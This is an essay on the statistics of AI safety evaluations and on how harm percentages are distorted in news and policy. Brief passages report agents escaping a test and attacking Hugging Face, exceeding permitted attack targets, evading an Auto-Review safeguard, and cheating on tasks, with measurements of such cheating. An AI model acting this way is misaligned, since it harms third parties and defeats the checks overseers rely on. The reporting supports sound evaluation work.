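AI developers usually publish a *system card* with each model they release, a report on the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. They compare the rates in the card with those of an earlier model or with a release threshold. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. A small sample can often support that kind of claim, but it can seldom show that a rate is below a low threshold.

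### One count, two verdicts

Suppose a developer will release a medical chatbot only if fewer than 1% of its answers are severe. Experts grade 100 randomly drawn answers and find none severe. The point estimate is 0%, so the chatbot passes. But the 95% upper bound is 3%, so a developer that uses the upper bound would withhold the chatbot. No chatbot could pass that stricter test with only 100 graded answers. By the exact version of the rule of three, passing requires 299 graded answers with none severe, or 473 with one severe.

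The next table assumes that experts grade 299 answers. The chatbot passes with up to 2 severe answers if the threshold applies to the point estimate, but only with none if it applies to the upper bound.

| True severe-harm rate | Chance of passing on the point estimate | Chance of passing on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 81% | 22% |
| 1% | 42% | 5% |
| 2% | 6% | 0.2% |

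A release rule based on the point estimate approves 42% of chatbots whose true severe-harm rate is exactly at the limit. A rule based on the upper bound rejects nearly all of those chatbots, but it also rejects 78% of chatbots whose true rate is half the limit.

### Better than the last model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and the new model did so in 0%.

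OpenAI compares how often Sol and Astra went too far but doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 25 for each model, Sol went too far in 12 and Astra in none. That would be very strong evidence of improvement, but Astra's true rate could still be as high as 11%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

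OpenAI also ran a much larger test. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's commentary, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as Sol and never tried to get around a safeguard called Auto-Review, compared with 5% for Sol. If all the tasks were independent and gave Astra an opportunity to try, the upper bound on its rate of attempts would be about 1 in 18,000. With so many tasks, chance is a smaller concern than whether the flagging system misses cases and whether the simulated tasks resemble real ones.

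Small differences between models are much harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from a virology test that the company had updated to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version. On the new one the order reversed, with scores of 0.55 and 0.59, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic sensibly does not treat these differences as meaningful. But if each model only has to be about as safe as its predecessor, several increases in risk that are too small to detect can add up to a large one.

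### Expert ratings in Anthropic's biology tests

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known weapon, and the company treats its recent models as having reached it. The higher one covers models that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Both thresholds are defined in words, so someone has to decide what test result would count as crossing them.

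In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold. Part of the evidence came from specialists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They rated their own scenarios rather than a random sample from a larger set. They scored the model's usefulness from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to that of a world-leading expert).

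Two chemistry experts rated the model 3, meaning comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. The median of those three scores is 3 and the mean is 2. The biology experts' median was 2. Anthropic plots the individual ratings but gives no interval for them. It also notes that no expert had yet given any model a 4. That is relevant evidence, but even if none of ten experts gave a 4, the result would be compatible with 26% of similar experts giving one.

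Anthropic also ran an exercise with a harmless goal, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to write a research plan. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model "largely overcome the expertise gap".

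Five plans are too few to support that conclusion. There are only ten ways to pick two plans out of five, so a grader guessing at random would identify both specialist plans one time in ten. Even a perfect result would therefore have been weak evidence of a difference, and the failure to find a reliable difference is little evidence that none exists. The specialist teams did score slightly higher on average.

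Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said the task would have been impossible without the model. The 95% Wilson interval for 7 out of 9 is 45% to 94%, even ignoring that teammates may have influenced each other. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what any safety evaluation measured and what claims that supports. This evaluation measured participants' opinions about work they had not attempted without the model. A control group without the model would have provided much better evidence.

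The next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its system card's results for two new tasks. 13 of 16 participants on one task and 14 of 16 on the other said the work would be impossible in 16 hours without the model. The interval for 13 of 16 is 57% to 93%, so the result is indistinguishable from September's. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

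Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. It released Fable 5.2 to everyone with strong biology safeguards and limited the more permissive Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed with the threshold decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, readers can't tell how close the model came or whether a larger sample could have changed the outcome. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to expand its human-run evaluations and work with outside groups on new ones.

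### Trials with novices

A controlled trial can estimate how much difference a model makes, because some participants work without it. In May 2025 Anthropic reported one for Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people. Graders scored the plans against a rubric, and the average scores were 25% ± 13% with the internet alone and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4, a ratio of 2.53. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the trial among more than ten chemical and biological evaluations in the Opus 4 system card and describes the card as highly detailed.

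The ratio of 2.53 is much less certain than its two decimal places suggest. If the ±13 figures are 95% margins, the ratio could be from about 1.6 to 5.4. If they are standard errors, the control group's true score could be close to zero, so the data put no upper limit on the ratio.

Anthropic decided that it couldn't clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for stricter safeguards. It released the model with those safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model needed them. This is close to deciding by the upper bound of an uncertainty interval, and a larger trial might have shown that the precaution was unnecessary.

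Anthropic measured later models in a similar way. *Section 2*, an online summary of the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical failures with that model, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Participants using Opus 4.5 thus averaged one fewer failure than those using the newer Opus 4.6. Unless Opus 4.6 really was worse at this, a gap of that size can come from who happened to take part or how they were graded. The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 is not much larger, at 1.3.

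A larger trial measured work in a laboratory rather than written plans. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 novices with language models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

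The models may have had a large effect even though the difference was not significant. From these counts, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates is about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have cut success by four fifths or almost tripled it. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The other results lean towards some benefit. Participants with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and their estimated success on a typical task in a pooled analysis was about 1.4 times that of the others, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

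The trial rules out a large absolute effect. The upper end of the interval for novices with language models is about 13%, so models from mid-2025 did not enable most novices to finish the work. That was reassuring about those models, but they are more than a year old and current ones are much stronger.

### When one success is enough

Showing that a model can do something dangerous takes far fewer observations than showing that it can't. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI relied on benchmarks and expert-led tests. In one test, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them to break out of a browser's protections and run commands on the computer.

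*Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 severe flaws in a browser component. OpenAI chose recent flaws because older ones might have been in the model's training data. Twenty flaws are enough to show that a model can exploit some of them, but a model that failed on all 20 might still succeed on 14% of similar flaws. An expert test can therefore show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but a failed attempt doesn't establish that the model is below it.

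Developers also use "upper bound" to mean something other than a confidence limit. In a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI explains that it counts a model's refusals as successes in some capability tests to get a "conservative upper bound on performance". This allows for the possibility that the model could have done the tasks it refused, but not for sampling error. If a model solved 10 of 50 tasks and refused another 5, OpenAI would report 30%, but the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval would be 44%.

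Google deals with uncertainty by setting alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines a Critical Capability Level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, that model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. An alert threshold allows for measurement error only if the gap between the two levels is larger than the error, so Google would need to publish both the gap and the error for readers to check this.

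### Many runs of 25 scenarios

Independent testers have small samples too. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a ranking of 20 models by how often their agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each scenario variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% (interval 1.2% to 7.8%) and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

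In an average over 25 scenarios, each scenario can add up to four percentage points. A model that cheated in only one scenario would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of that scenario's runs and 4% if it cheated in all of them. The gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 could therefore come from one scenario, no matter how many times Gray Swan ran it.

If a model either always or never cheats in each scenario, cheating in one of the 25 scenarios gives an interval of 0.7% to 20% for its cheating rate. The published interval for Opus 5.5 is narrower, which would be reasonable if it cheated occasionally in several scenarios. Large differences between models are credible in either case. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs on the same scenarios, and no plausible choice of scenarios would bring its rate close to Astra's.

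Faisal describes Astra's score as 0.8% of scenarios, which is impossible with 25 scenarios, since one is already 4%. This confusion of units matters more when people compare studies. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) contrasts earlier cheating rates of 0.3% and 3.4% on a cybersecurity test with a new rate of 37.1%. But the 0.3% is a share of all logs, while the other two are shares of successful attempts. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the standard instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time, or 26.1% without counting passes that involved cheating. So 15.4% of all attempts with those instructions were passes that involved cheating, less than half the 37.1% rate.

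A cheating rate that is only a lower bound can't show that a model is below a threshold. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured cheating with an automated monitor, which it revised several times to reduce false alarms. It used examples that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. The institute describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cheating.

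### Tiny rates and 800 million users

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, estimates how often ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental-health emergency. OpenAI analysed real use against definitions it had developed with clinicians. About 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the user percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

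Random error hardly matters here. A sample of one million users with a rate of 0.07% would contain 700 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the 95% interval would be about 0.065% to 0.075%. Among 800 million users, that is 520,000 to 600,000 people.

Errors in detection could be far larger. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on one harmless message in 100,000, and the average user sends 20 messages a week. It would wrongly flag about 0.02% of users, or 160,000 people. At 3.5 false alarms per 100,000 messages, false alarms alone would produce the entire 0.07%. Missed cases would lower the estimate, and a detector that caught only half of the real cases would halve it. Multiplying by the number of users leaves the relative error unchanged but turns a few hundredths of a percentage point into hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement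 could change the numbers significantly, but it did not publish the false-alarm rate readers would need to judge by how much.

The announcement also reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a chatbot response was desirable, after grading more than 1,800 responses to difficult mental-health conversations. These agreement rates do not apply to the prevalence estimates, and they are not evidence of how often clinicians would agree that a user was in an emergency. The prevalence estimates describe ChatGPT's users and do not measure how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped.

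### The case for and against upper bounds

Requiring the upper bound on the severe-harm rate to fall below the release threshold puts the burden of proof on the developer. This is appropriate if severe harm is irreversible, because releasing a dangerous model is then worse than delaying a safe one. The requirement also gives developers a reason to grade more answers. If the rule uses the point estimate instead, a developer can improve its chances of passing by grading fewer. For a chatbot with a severe-harm rate of 5%, the chance that experts find no severely harmful answers is 36% if they grade 20 answers, but less than 1% if they grade 100.

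The objection to requiring an upper bound below the limit is that, with the samples developers actually collect, it would block nearly every release. No model, however safe, can meet a 1% limit with only 100 graded answers. Even 299 answers are too few if the developer tests many kinds of harm separately. Suppose it tests 20 kinds, with 299 answers for each, and the model's true rate is 0.1% for each kind. That rate is a tenth of the limit, but the model would pass all 20 tests only about once in 400 attempts, so the result would depend mostly on luck even after experts had graded almost 6,000 answers. Blocking a release can also leave people using a worse model, as when a chatbot with a severe-harm rate of 3% stays in use because its replacement's upper bound is 1.5%.

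Planning a larger sample removes part of the conflict. With 628 graded answers, a developer can accept up to 2 severe ones and keep the upper bound below 1%. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.25% would pass about 79% of the time, compared with 47% if experts graded 299 answers. Grading 628 answers at half an hour each takes 314 hours of expert time, which a large developer can afford, at least for the most serious kinds of harm.

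An upper bound above the release threshold could trigger stronger safeguards or restricted access, as Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4 did, rather than stop the release. This seems the better use of an upper bound when samples are small, because an unnecessary safeguard usually does less harm than a cancelled release, although safeguards also block legitimate work.

Either rule requires the developer to state the limit, the sample size and the bound before testing begins. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or falsify. Cotra is mainly concerned with loss of control over AI, which has no settled methods of measurement. A developer could commit to a testable claim about severe-harm rates now, because methods for measuring them already exist.

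## How harm percentages reach headlines and policy

Most people who have heard a severe-harm rate saw it in a news story and have never seen the study behind it. The number had often passed through a press release and a summary for journalists first. The 22% from the Copilot study is easy to trace because many of the pages that repeated it are still public.

### The route of the 22%

If 22% of all 500 Copilot answers had been severe, that would be 110 answers. The experts' ratings add up to only 4.4 answers, all from the 20 that the researchers had picked. To make the difference clear, a writer has to mention the 20 answers and how the researchers picked them. The confidence interval of 10% to 40% shows that the figure is rough even for answers like those 20.

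Andrikyan and colleagues put all of this in their abstract, which describes the 20 as a "preselected subset of inaccurate chatbot answers". The paper appeared online on 1 October 2024. Ten days later the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, issued a press release that kept the 20 answers and the selection criteria but dropped the interval. The release improved on the abstract by including the finding that the experts thought harm highly likely in only 3% of the ratings. But the 20 answers first appeared about halfway down, after a general warning to patients not to rely on chatbots for drug information.

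Scimex, a science news portal for journalists, published its own summary, *Don't ditch your human GP for Dr Chatbot quite yet*, above the full press release. The summary mentions the 20 answers and calls them inaccurate, but gives no interval. It also contains two new mistakes. It says readers would need a "medical degree" to follow the answers, whereas the press release said degree-level education, and it gives the share of answers with inaccuracies as 24% instead of 26%.

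*AI Medical Advice Risks* (Pernet, 2024), published on 15 October by the trade site TechRepublic, did not mention the 20 answers. It reported a "22% Harm Rate with Copilot Use" and listed the percentages as shares of the chatbot's responses. Pernet also mistook the Scimex summary and the journal article for two separate studies, so readers seemed to be getting two independent warnings.

Windows Central's *42% of AI answers were considered to lead to moderate or mild* (2024) gave the correct category for the 42% in its headline, but its opening summary said those answers could lead to "serious harm". Another version of the headline said Copilot's advice could cause severe harm "at least 22% of the time". "At least" presents an estimate as a lower bound, but the 20 graded answers support a lower bound of 0.9% for all 500 answers.

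Windows Central quoted Scimex as writing "Only 54% of answers agreed with the scientific consensus". A later copy of the Scimex summary limits that percentage to the 20 rated answers. Either Scimex corrected its summary after publication, or Windows Central shortened the quotation without marking the cut.

The figure then entered two databases that collect cases of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 838* relies only on the Windows Central article. Its editor added a full citation of the paper, so a careful reader can still find the missing information. But the entry changes the 42% for mild or moderate harm to "moderate to severe harm", and it lists Copilot's users and the general public among the parties allegedly harmed. It dates the incident 25 April 2024, the day the researchers submitted their paper, although no patient was harmed that day or took part in the study.

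The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news about AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Provides Dangerous Medical Advice* mentions 500 queries but not the 20 answers, and it describes harm that the advice "caused". The monitor classified the case as an incident rather than a hazard, but it classified one of the four Italian news stories behind the entry as a hazard because nobody had reported harm to real patients. All four stories should have been classified as hazards. The OECD states that the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

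| Source | Mentions the 20 answers | Mentions how researchers picked them | Gives the interval | What the 22% appears to describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrikyan and colleagues, abstract | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 preselected answers |
| BMJ Group, press release | Yes | Yes | No | 20 poor or risky answers |
| Scimex, later copy | Yes | Partly ("inaccurate") | No | 20 inaccurate answers |
| Pernet, TechRepublic | No | No | No | Copilot's answers |
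| Windows Central | No | No | No | Copilot's answers |
| AI Incident Database | No, but cites the paper | No | No | Copilot's responses |
| OECD monitor | No | Only a trace ("incorrect advice") | No | Incorrect advice among 500 queries |

Other outlets went further. Rusanov (2024), in *22% of Copilot medical advice can kill*, merged severe harm with death and reported that a fifth of Copilot's tips could be fatal. *AI chatbots can give medical advice that could lead to death*, on diabetes.co.uk, applied the figure to "one in five answers" to common questions about prescription drugs.

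The US patient-safety agency AHRQ did much better in its short summary of the study by Andrikyan and colleagues. The agency reported the mean completeness and accuracy for the full set, noted that experts evaluated 20 of the questions, and left out the 22% severe-harm rate.

The interval was dropped first, but omitting that the graded answers were a selected subset was more misleading. A headline saying that 22% of Copilot's answers could cause severe harm would be wrong even with a margin of error, because the rate for all 500 answers could be as low as 0.9%, far below the interval's lower limit of 10%. Reporting an interval for the wrong population can also make a claim look more careful than it is.

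Neither database entry mentions a hearing, regulation or safety ranking that used the 22% figure, so the entries are not evidence that it influenced policy. But an official looking for examples of AI harm could easily find the figure in them, where it appears without the word "subset".

### Other percentages that lost their sample

Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that the researchers had written 60 scenarios and collected nearly 1,000 responses. Both numbers are right, but the article does not mention that the 52% rate of missed emergencies comes from only four vignettes about two illnesses. It did include the lead researcher's comment that the chatbot handled textbook emergencies well, and OpenAI's objection that the study didn't reflect typical use. Less than two weeks later, OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice,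 studies warn* (2026) attributed the 52% rate to "the bots" in general.

PPC Land dropped the "up to" from NOHARM's 22.2% in its title but kept it in the text. The article made bigger mistakes about the baseline of doing nothing, which had 29 severe errors per 100 cases. It said in one passage that every AI system made fewer severe errors than this baseline, and in another that every system made more. Both claims are wrong by the article's own figures, because the best model made 11.8 severe errors and the worst made 40.1.

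PPC Land also misreported 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases as 11.8 severely harmful cases per 100. One case can contain several errors, so the worst models could make about 40 severe errors per 100 cases while the highest share of cases with any severe error was 22.2%.

News headlines about the *BMJ Open* audit of five chatbots changed the experts' rating category. The experts rated about 50% of the answers problematic, including 30% of all answers that they rated only "somewhat" problematic. AIhub called all of the problematic answers wrong in its headline, *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026). CIDRAP used "poor" in its headline and explained in the article that the researchers had designed the questions as a stress test.

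### Deaths from medical error

American hospitals provide the best-documented case of an uncertain harm estimate that did change policy. The Institute of Medicine's estimate of 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year came from its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*. The upper figure extrapolates from about 30,000 patient records in New York:

33.6 million admissions × 3.7% with an injury from care × 13.6% of those fatal × 58% preventable ≈ 98,000

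The lower figure comes from a similar study in Colorado and Utah, where both injuries and deaths were less common. The range therefore reflects the difference between two studies' estimates. It is not a confidence interval, and it leaves out the disagreement between reviewers that Hayward and Hofer later measured.

The report had a large effect anyway. Congress held hearings, and in February 2000 President Clinton endorsed the report's goal of halving preventable errors within five years. Congress also gave AHRQ $50 million for patient safety research. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protected hospitals that reported incidents confidentially and provided for the national network of databases that AHRQ now runs.

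Martin Makary and Michael Daniel published a much higher estimate in their 2016 *BMJ* paper, *Medical error—the third leading cause of death in the US*. They averaged the death rates from four studies and multiplied the result by 35.4 million hospital admissions, which gave about 251,000 deaths a year. One study used billing data. In the other three, reviewers had read the records of just under 4,000 admissions and found that care had contributed to 35 deaths.

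| Study | Deaths found | Share treated as preventable | Extrapolated deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare patients, US health department | 12 | 44% | about 220,000 |
| Three hospitals | 9 | 100% | about 400,000 |
| Ten North Carolina hospitals | 14 | 63% | about 135,000 |

The study of three hospitals covered 795 admissions, so each of its nine deaths stood for about 45,000 deaths a year, roughly the entire lower estimate from 1999. The Clopper–Pearson interval for nine deaths runs from about 180,000 to 760,000 deaths a year. The researchers had not judged which deaths were preventable, so the 100% preventable share is an assumption. Makary and Daniel gave no interval for their average.

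In *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (2017), Kaveh Shojania and Mary Dixon-Woods criticised the calculation for extrapolating from so few deaths in studies that were not designed to count deaths from error. The result would also mean that errors caused about a third of all deaths in US hospitals, whereas reviews of deaths in English hospitals had found that roughly 4% to 5% were preventable. Shojania and Dixon-Woods also worried that arguments about the death toll would distract from the many errors that injure patients without killing them.

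Later evidence supports critics of the 2016 figure. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin and colleagues, 2020) pooled eight studies in which reviewers had examined deaths directly. It estimated that 3.1% of hospital deaths were preventable, or about 22,000 a year in the US, less than a tenth of the 2016 figure. Medical error is still commonly called the "third leading cause of death".

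The imprecision also made it hard to tell whether the policy worked. Deaths could have halved from 98,000 to 49,000 and still been inside the original range, so the five-year goal could have been met without anyone being able to confirm it from such estimates. Someone comparing the 1999 and 2016 figures would conclude that deaths had at least doubled during 16 years of safety work, although the main change was the method of counting.

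### What happens in press releases

Exaggeration in health news is often already present in the press release. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 British universities with the journal articles and 668 resulting news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article, and they examined three kinds: advice to readers, causal claims from correlational studies, and claims about humans from research on animals or cells. Between 33% and 40% of the press releases contained exaggeration, depending on the kind of claim, and news stories were much more likely to contain it when the press release did.

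Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, repeated the analysis for 534 press releases from leading journals. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, tried to replicate the university results using releases from 2014 and 2015. The odds ratio in the next table is the odds of exaggerated news after an exaggerated release divided by the odds after an accurate one. A ratio of 1 means no association.

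| Study | Kind of claim | News exaggerated after exaggerated release | News exaggerated after accurate release | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues, universities | Advice | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| | Causal | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| | Animals to humans | 86% | 10% | 56 |
| Sumner and colleagues, journals | Advice | 46% | 25% | 2.4 |
| | Causal | 80% | 26% | 10.9 |
| Bratton and colleagues, universities | Advice | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
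| | Causal | 82% | 16% | 23.7 |
| | Animals to humans | 72% | 9% | 26.5 |

The results for causal claims and animal research held up well, but the result for advice did not. Bratton and colleagues suspect the reason was their definition of exaggeration, which included a journalist's sensible reminder not to eat too much chocolate if the research paper hadn't made the same point.

None of these three studies found good evidence that exaggerated press releases get more coverage, although the usual excuse for exaggerating is that cautious releases get ignored. However, a Dutch study cited by Bratton and colleagues found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news (95% interval 1.02 to 2.04). Across the 996 releases in their two datasets, Sumner and colleagues found no loss of coverage when a release contained a caveat, and the odds that the news included one were more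 than nine times as high.

All of this evidence is observational, and an exciting topic might lead press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices. Before each of 312 releases went out, they randomly decided whether to suggest more accurate causal wording, an explicit caveat, both or neither, and the press offices could refuse the suggestions.

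News headlines matched the strength of the evidence in 56% of cases when the team had intended to correct the press release's wording and 52% when it had not. Caveats appeared in 15% of news stories against 10%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Coverage was 55% with or without the corrected wording. The effects were small partly because many releases in the control group already used careful wording. Grouping the releases by what they actually contained shows larger differences but loses the benefit of randomisation. Even then, when a release included a statement about causality, only 20% of the news stories did.

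That last figure fits the Copilot case. BMJ Group's release described the 20 answers correctly, but several outlets left that description out. If Scimex's summary originally lacked it too, the outlets that relied on Scimex may have repeated what they read, which would be consistent with the observational studies. Either way, a good press release seems necessary but not sufficient for accurate coverage. The results above cover advice, causal claims and animal research but not selection rules or intervals, so applying them to severe-harm rates requires some extrapolation.

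But press officers can change their habits. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported fewer causal overstatements in press releases after the earlier research came out (*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*).

### Whether a range costs trust

Authors and press officers may leave out an interval because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). People read short texts on topics such as unemployment, migration or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a point estimate, while others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

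In pooled data from the four experiments, a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

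The team then ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, surveying 1,531 readers of an article on the British labour market. Some had read that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others that it was an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range considered the figure less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as other readers did.

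A range of 10% to 40% might alarm people more than an unemployment rate known to within 0.2 points. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested a similar range in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. For a third of the participants, they added a range of 10% to 34%. On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points. Trust in the source fell by 0.06 points, which was not statistically significant. These losses were small, but stating uncertainty did not increase trust in any of their comparisons.

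Newer studies mostly agree. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the studies showed no effect. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found that reporting technical uncertainty, such as a range or margin of error, did not change credibility but made attitudes slightly less favourable.

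There are exceptions. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* reported two randomised trials in which a margin of error combined with plain language made information seem less trustworthy to Norwegians but had no clear effect on Americans. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that communicating uncertainty lowered trust among people who already agreed with the evidence and raised it among people who didn't. Someone who already distrusts chatbots might therefore trust the 22% less after seeing its interval, while an enthusiast might take it more seriously.

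It is also reasonable to trust a number slightly less when it is rough. Doctorate-level readers in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* gave studies with small samples an average confidence rating of 49.8, compared with 72.5 for studies with large samples. Readers of "22% Harm Rate" could not make that adjustment because neither the headline nor the article gave the sample size for the harm ratings.

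### When a rough figure is good enough

The case for publicising an alarming but imprecise number is that it can get people to act on a real problem, as *To Err Is Human* did. Stelfox and colleagues (2006), in *The "To Err is Human" report and the patient safety literature*, found that articles on patient safety rose from 59 to 164 per 100,000 medical publications after the report appeared. Other influences may have contributed, but a report estimating "somewhere between a few thousand and 100,000 deaths" would probably have attracted less attention. Few people would now argue that hospitals should have waited for a better estimate before dealing with drug mix-ups.

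Some evidence also suggests that reporting uncertainty makes people less cautious. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, participants who saw a margin of error were less likely to say they would wear glasses as protection against COVID-19. The researchers considered this a logical response to weaker evidence. A doctor who wants patients to stop trusting a chatbot's advice on warfarin may see this finding as a reason to leave the margin of error out of a reported harm rate.

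An inflated rate can also lead to the wrong policy. In NOHARM, most severe errors were omissions. According to PPC Land, models with an intermediate level of restraint were safest, and the most restrained model, OpenAI's o3 mini, ranked poorly on safety. A regulator who hears only that a fifth of a chatbot's medical advice could kill might require chatbots to say less, which could increase the harm the regulator meant to prevent.

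The damage to credibility is harder to measure. The trust experiments compared a number with and without its range, but didn't test what happens when people later learn that a headline figure came from 20 hand-picked answers. Such a figure does give a developer an easy reply. Microsoft could truthfully answer "22% of Copilot medical advice can kill" by pointing out how the researchers chose the answers, without addressing the outdated kidney limits for metformin that Copilot was giving to patients.

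How much precision the public needs depends on what the figure is for. Advising patients to check a chatbot's drug information with a pharmacist has few downsides, and it is good advice whether 1% or 22% of answers are dangerous. Here, "experts found answers that could kill a patient" is accurate and alarming enough without a percentage. Banning a chatbot, setting a legal limit on harmful answers or choosing between two products requires a more precise figure, because the chatbot might be safer than whatever patients would use instead if the rate is 1%, but almost certainly would not be if it is 22%.

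## What a report of a severe-harm rate should state

Several organisations have published guidance since 2025 on how to report tests of AI systems. Authors can follow the guidance that fits expert-graded health advice without reporting how they chose the answers that experts graded. Only the guidance for other kinds of test covers that choice.

### What existing guidance covers

*Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) presents a checklist called the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART). The checklist is based on a review of 137 earlier studies, a survey of 531 clinicians, researchers and others, and meetings of a 48-member panel. Fewer than 40% of the earlier studies had reported basics such as the date of the queries or the number of prompts.

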